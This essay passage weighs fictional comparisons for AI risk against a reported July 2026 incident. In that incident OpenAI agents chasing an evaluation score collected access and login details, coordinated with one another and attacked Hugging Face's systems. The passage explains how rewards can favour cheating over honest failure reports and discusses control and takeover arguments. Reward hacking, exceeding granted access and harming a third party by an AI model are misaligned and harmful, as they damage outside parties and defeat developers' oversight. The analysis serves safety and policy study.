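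The resulting policy is to look for conflicts in a system's instructions and give it an acceptable way to report failure. But HAL is a misleading picture of the danger because it is one machine with one voice, and its crew soon notice that something is wrong. When 1,200 agents wrote to each other in abbreviations, three experts needed a great deal of AI assistance to work out what had happened. The story is also misleading because it suggests that removing one bad order would have solved everything.

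King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he can't eat. Genie stories often work the same way, with a wish granted exactly as worded. The harm comes from a goal that leaves out something people care about. Rojas cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks the danger comes from giving a very capable machine to people who can't fully and accurately state what they want. Rojas's own example is a passenger who asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told that this doesn't mean driving through a playground.

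OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but a score is only a stand-in for skill. The agents went after the score. A simple calculation shows how training could produce such behaviour. Suppose that developers reward a pass with 1 point and everything else with 0. On an impossible task, an honest report of failure earns nothing, while an attempt to cheat that works one time in twenty earns 0.05 of a point on average. Training will therefore favour cheating, even though it rarely works. If each failed attempt costs a tenth of a point, the average for cheating becomes

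0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045

and honesty is the better choice. Developers could get the same result by giving more than 0.05 of a point for an honest report. The calculation assumes that they catch every failed attempt and are never fooled about a successful one, which is optimistic. It also shows only how training could have led to the July attack, since the researchers didn't investigate what actually did.

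The Midas comparison explains the agents' main motive better than the others do, but the agents did not follow their instructions literally. The instructions told them which weakness to use, so a genie that obeyed the exact words would have stopped. The agents understood this and carried on in pursuit of the score. People who rely on the Midas story may conclude that they only need to word their requests more carefully, but the instructions in July were fairly clear. The remedy is to change what developers reward and how they test.

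Pursuit of a score also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up runs they had little chance of passing, so they lost almost nothing. But others shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, when an agent pursuing only its own score would have spent that time on its own work.

### Cleverer rivals

A human rival with superhuman abilities, such as *Star Trek*'s Khan, is dangerous because he is both ambitious and more able than the people around him. AI systems share some of that ability, but it is an open question whether they have anything like his ambition. Boudry warns against projecting the aims of evolved creatures onto machines, noting that deception in biology serves an animal's own survival or reproduction. Language models did not evolve from ancestors that had to compete for food or mates.

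Sixty-six of the 100 agents, however, wanted shared infrastructure or login details. Access is useful for almost any task, so even a system with no ambition may collect it and appear to be grabbing power. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ones running its own task. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, whereas Khan wouldn't lose interest in a ship he had nearly captured. Because of this difference, people might prevent some power-seeking by making the power useless for the task.

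Comparing AI to a rival such as Khan, the engineered human in Star Trek, suggests treating it as societies treat ambitious people, with divided powers and outside checks. That is good advice even if AI has no ambition. The comparison is misleading because Khan has human motives and, unlike a model that developers can copy, human limits.

Writers make the reverse mistake about engineered humans. Yudkowsky describes journalists who hear about brain-computer interfaces and ask whether the future will contain the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*. The Borg are fictional, so they are no evidence that a brain implant would make its owner less kind.

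The gorilla comparison has an advantage over the Khan comparison because it draws on a real case. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, mostly because people hunt them, clear their forests and spread disease. Very few of those people hate gorillas. Humans have power over gorillas because they are better at planning, making tools and working together, and they want the land for other purposes. Russell and others who use the comparison infer that humans could lose control of their future to machines that are merely indifferent to them.

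The July agents showed that kind of indifference. They used Hugging Face's computers to look for something useful, not out of hostility to the company. They also cooperated, which matters to the comparison because a lone human in a forest is not much of a threat to gorillas. The researchers think the agents together reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

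The comparison has two major limitations, however. Gorillas didn't build humans, and they can't inspect, retrain or switch us off. OpenAI could decide not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Hugging Face could lock the agents out, though only after they had got deep into its systems. Human domination has also affected animals differently. Rats and pigeons have thrived in cities, though they aren't cleverer than gorillas. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, but it doesn't show that humans would inevitably share the gorillas' fate.

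### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons threaten people because rival governments keep them ready to use, and an attack, a false alarm or an accident could set them off. Governments also compete over AI. JD Vance, for example, has worried that China would not pause its development. The comparison also makes a remedy easy to imagine, because governments have decades of experience with nuclear treaties and inspections.

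But a warhead has no goals and doesn't look for a way round its instructions. It goes off only if someone decides to use it or a mechanism fails. In July nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the system was doing much of what its developers had built it to do. Nuclear weapons are also hard to make because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, while anyone who steals a model's files can copy them. The closest equivalent to uranium is the specialised chips that developers need to train the largest models, which inspectors could count. Governments don't sell warheads to the public, but companies sell AI for good reasons, so rules that suit a weapon would get in the way of many harmless uses.

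Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do from its design, but developers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do in an unfamiliar situation. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns would still have to test the company's model to learn how it behaves.

| Comparison | Cause of harm | Evidence in current systems | Policy it suggests | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
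| Frankenstein's creature | Neglect leads to revenge | Poor supervision, but no sign of resentment | Makers stay responsible after launch | A well-treated machine will be grateful |
| *R.U.R.* and the Terminator | Machines fight exploitation or shutdown | Coordination, but no sign of hatred or a wish for freedom | Off switches, and people in charge of weapons | The danger begins when a machine wakes up |
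| HAL | Conflicting orders | Good, since many tasks had no permitted solution | Let systems report failure | One machine and one bad order |
| Genie or King Midas | A goal that leaves out what people want | Strongest, since nearly all sampled agents were after the scorer | Better rewards and tests | Careful wording is enough |
| Superhuman human rival | Ambition with superior ability | Agents sought access, apparently as a means | Divided powers and outside checks | Human motives and human limits |
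| Humans and gorillas | Indifference with superior ability | Indifference to a third party, but people could still shut the agents out | Solve control before building more capable systems | The outcome is inevitable |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry, misuse or accident | Rivalry, but no one ordered the July attack | Treaties and inspections | The machine does nothing by itself |

### How a comparison steers policy

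The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons and descriptions of AI and lists what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI "our creation" emphasises parental duties and the example that people set. Calling it an "optimisation process" draws attention to badly chosen targets and to the mistake of expecting a machine to behave like a person. Comparing it to nuclear weapons highlights arms races and the spread of the technology to other countries.

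A comparison can be wrong when someone uses it to make a prediction. For example, someone might have inferred from *R.U.R.* that agents would attack people to win their freedom, but that isn't what happened in July. Maas says that a comparison can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is true of a label that just draws attention to a topic.

Comparisons also have limited power. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But both groups favoured tougher policing overall. Vivid language doesn't reliably win campaigns either. Maas reports an argument that emphasising gruesome injuries helped campaigners get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned,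 but has worked less well against "killer robots".

Comparisons probably have more influence in law, because lawyers often have to fit a new thing into an old category. According to Maas, international lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison has very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. The choice of comparison also matters in proposals for an international AI organisation. One modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would carry out inspections, while one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would run joint research. People may disagree about which model to use because they disagree about whether AI is more like a nuclear bomb or a particle accelerator.

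Aviation might offer better ideas for handling incidents like the one in July. After a plane crash, investigators who don't work for the airline look for the cause and publish what they find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants something similar for AI. Outside researchers would examine whether a particular stage of training had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer those questions, because training and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the agreed scope.

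### Do the stories say more about people than about machines?

One of the two main arguments against AI horror stories is that they distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hermann (2020) makes this argument in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, which warns against treating fictional AI as a guide to real AI. Robots in films often stand for something human. For example, a Guardian article that Hermann cites treats the future in *Blade Runner 2049* as a comment on the world of 2017. Audiences who take such robots literally learn little about AI and may miss the film's point about people. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants gets less attention in films than it deserves because it makes a poor villain.

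Hermann is right that a film about a rebellious android is no guide to hiring software. The claim that imagined dangers distract from present harms has less support, at least for ordinary readers, since Hoes and Gilardi found no clear sign of it in their experiments. Present harms have also become harder to separate from imagined ones. An AI system that exceeds its limits and attacks a third party was mostly a subject for fiction in 2020, but in 2026 a real company had to deal with the aftermath of such an attack.

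The other argument is that the stories attribute to machines a kind of will that only living things have. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter claims that tales of AI that wants to survive, take resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. She opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human to do it and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter compared this story with transcripts of the test and calls it "wildly misleading". Harari's retelling turned a laboratory exercise into a horror story and made the machine seem more independent than it was.

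Gefter also draws on enactivism, the view that minds arise from living bodies that have to keep themselves alive. A language model has no such body, so on this view nothing is at stake for it. In a passage quoted by MerjaPolvinen (2026), a reader who recommended the essay online, Gefter concludes that today's systems show no evidence of goals of their own or a will to survive, and that the stories are "marketing copy". The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) similarly considers true agency in artificial systems extremely unlikely and wants debate to concentrate on the dangers and opportunities of the narrow AI that exists.

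Gefter's essay came out in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, which partly supports her argument. The agents mostly pursued what the test rewarded, and some gave up their own runs. But her argument is less reassuring than it seems, because the agents did considerable damage without a will to survive. The same is true of Jaeger's argument, since the agents made plans, assigned work and changed course when something failed, whether or not they had true agency.

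"Marketing copy" also describes the July incident poorly. Hugging Face was a real victim, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account of the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, which is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

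Experts disagree mostly about such forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists'. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about current facts. The guests aren't a fair sample of experts. Language models can also misread an argument, but two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers.

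Two of those speakers, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argue by comparison, and neither uses a film. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy says that keeping a superintelligence under control for ever is like building a perpetual motion machine. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a law that rules out controlling AI. Yampolskiy's view has better support in the history of software, since no one has kept a complex program free of errors indefinitely. A spam filter is useful although it misses some junk, because one bad email rarely does much harm. LeCun's comparison therefore holds only as long as people can recover from the failures that get through, which is one of the main points on which Koçak and colleagues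 found the two men disagreeing.
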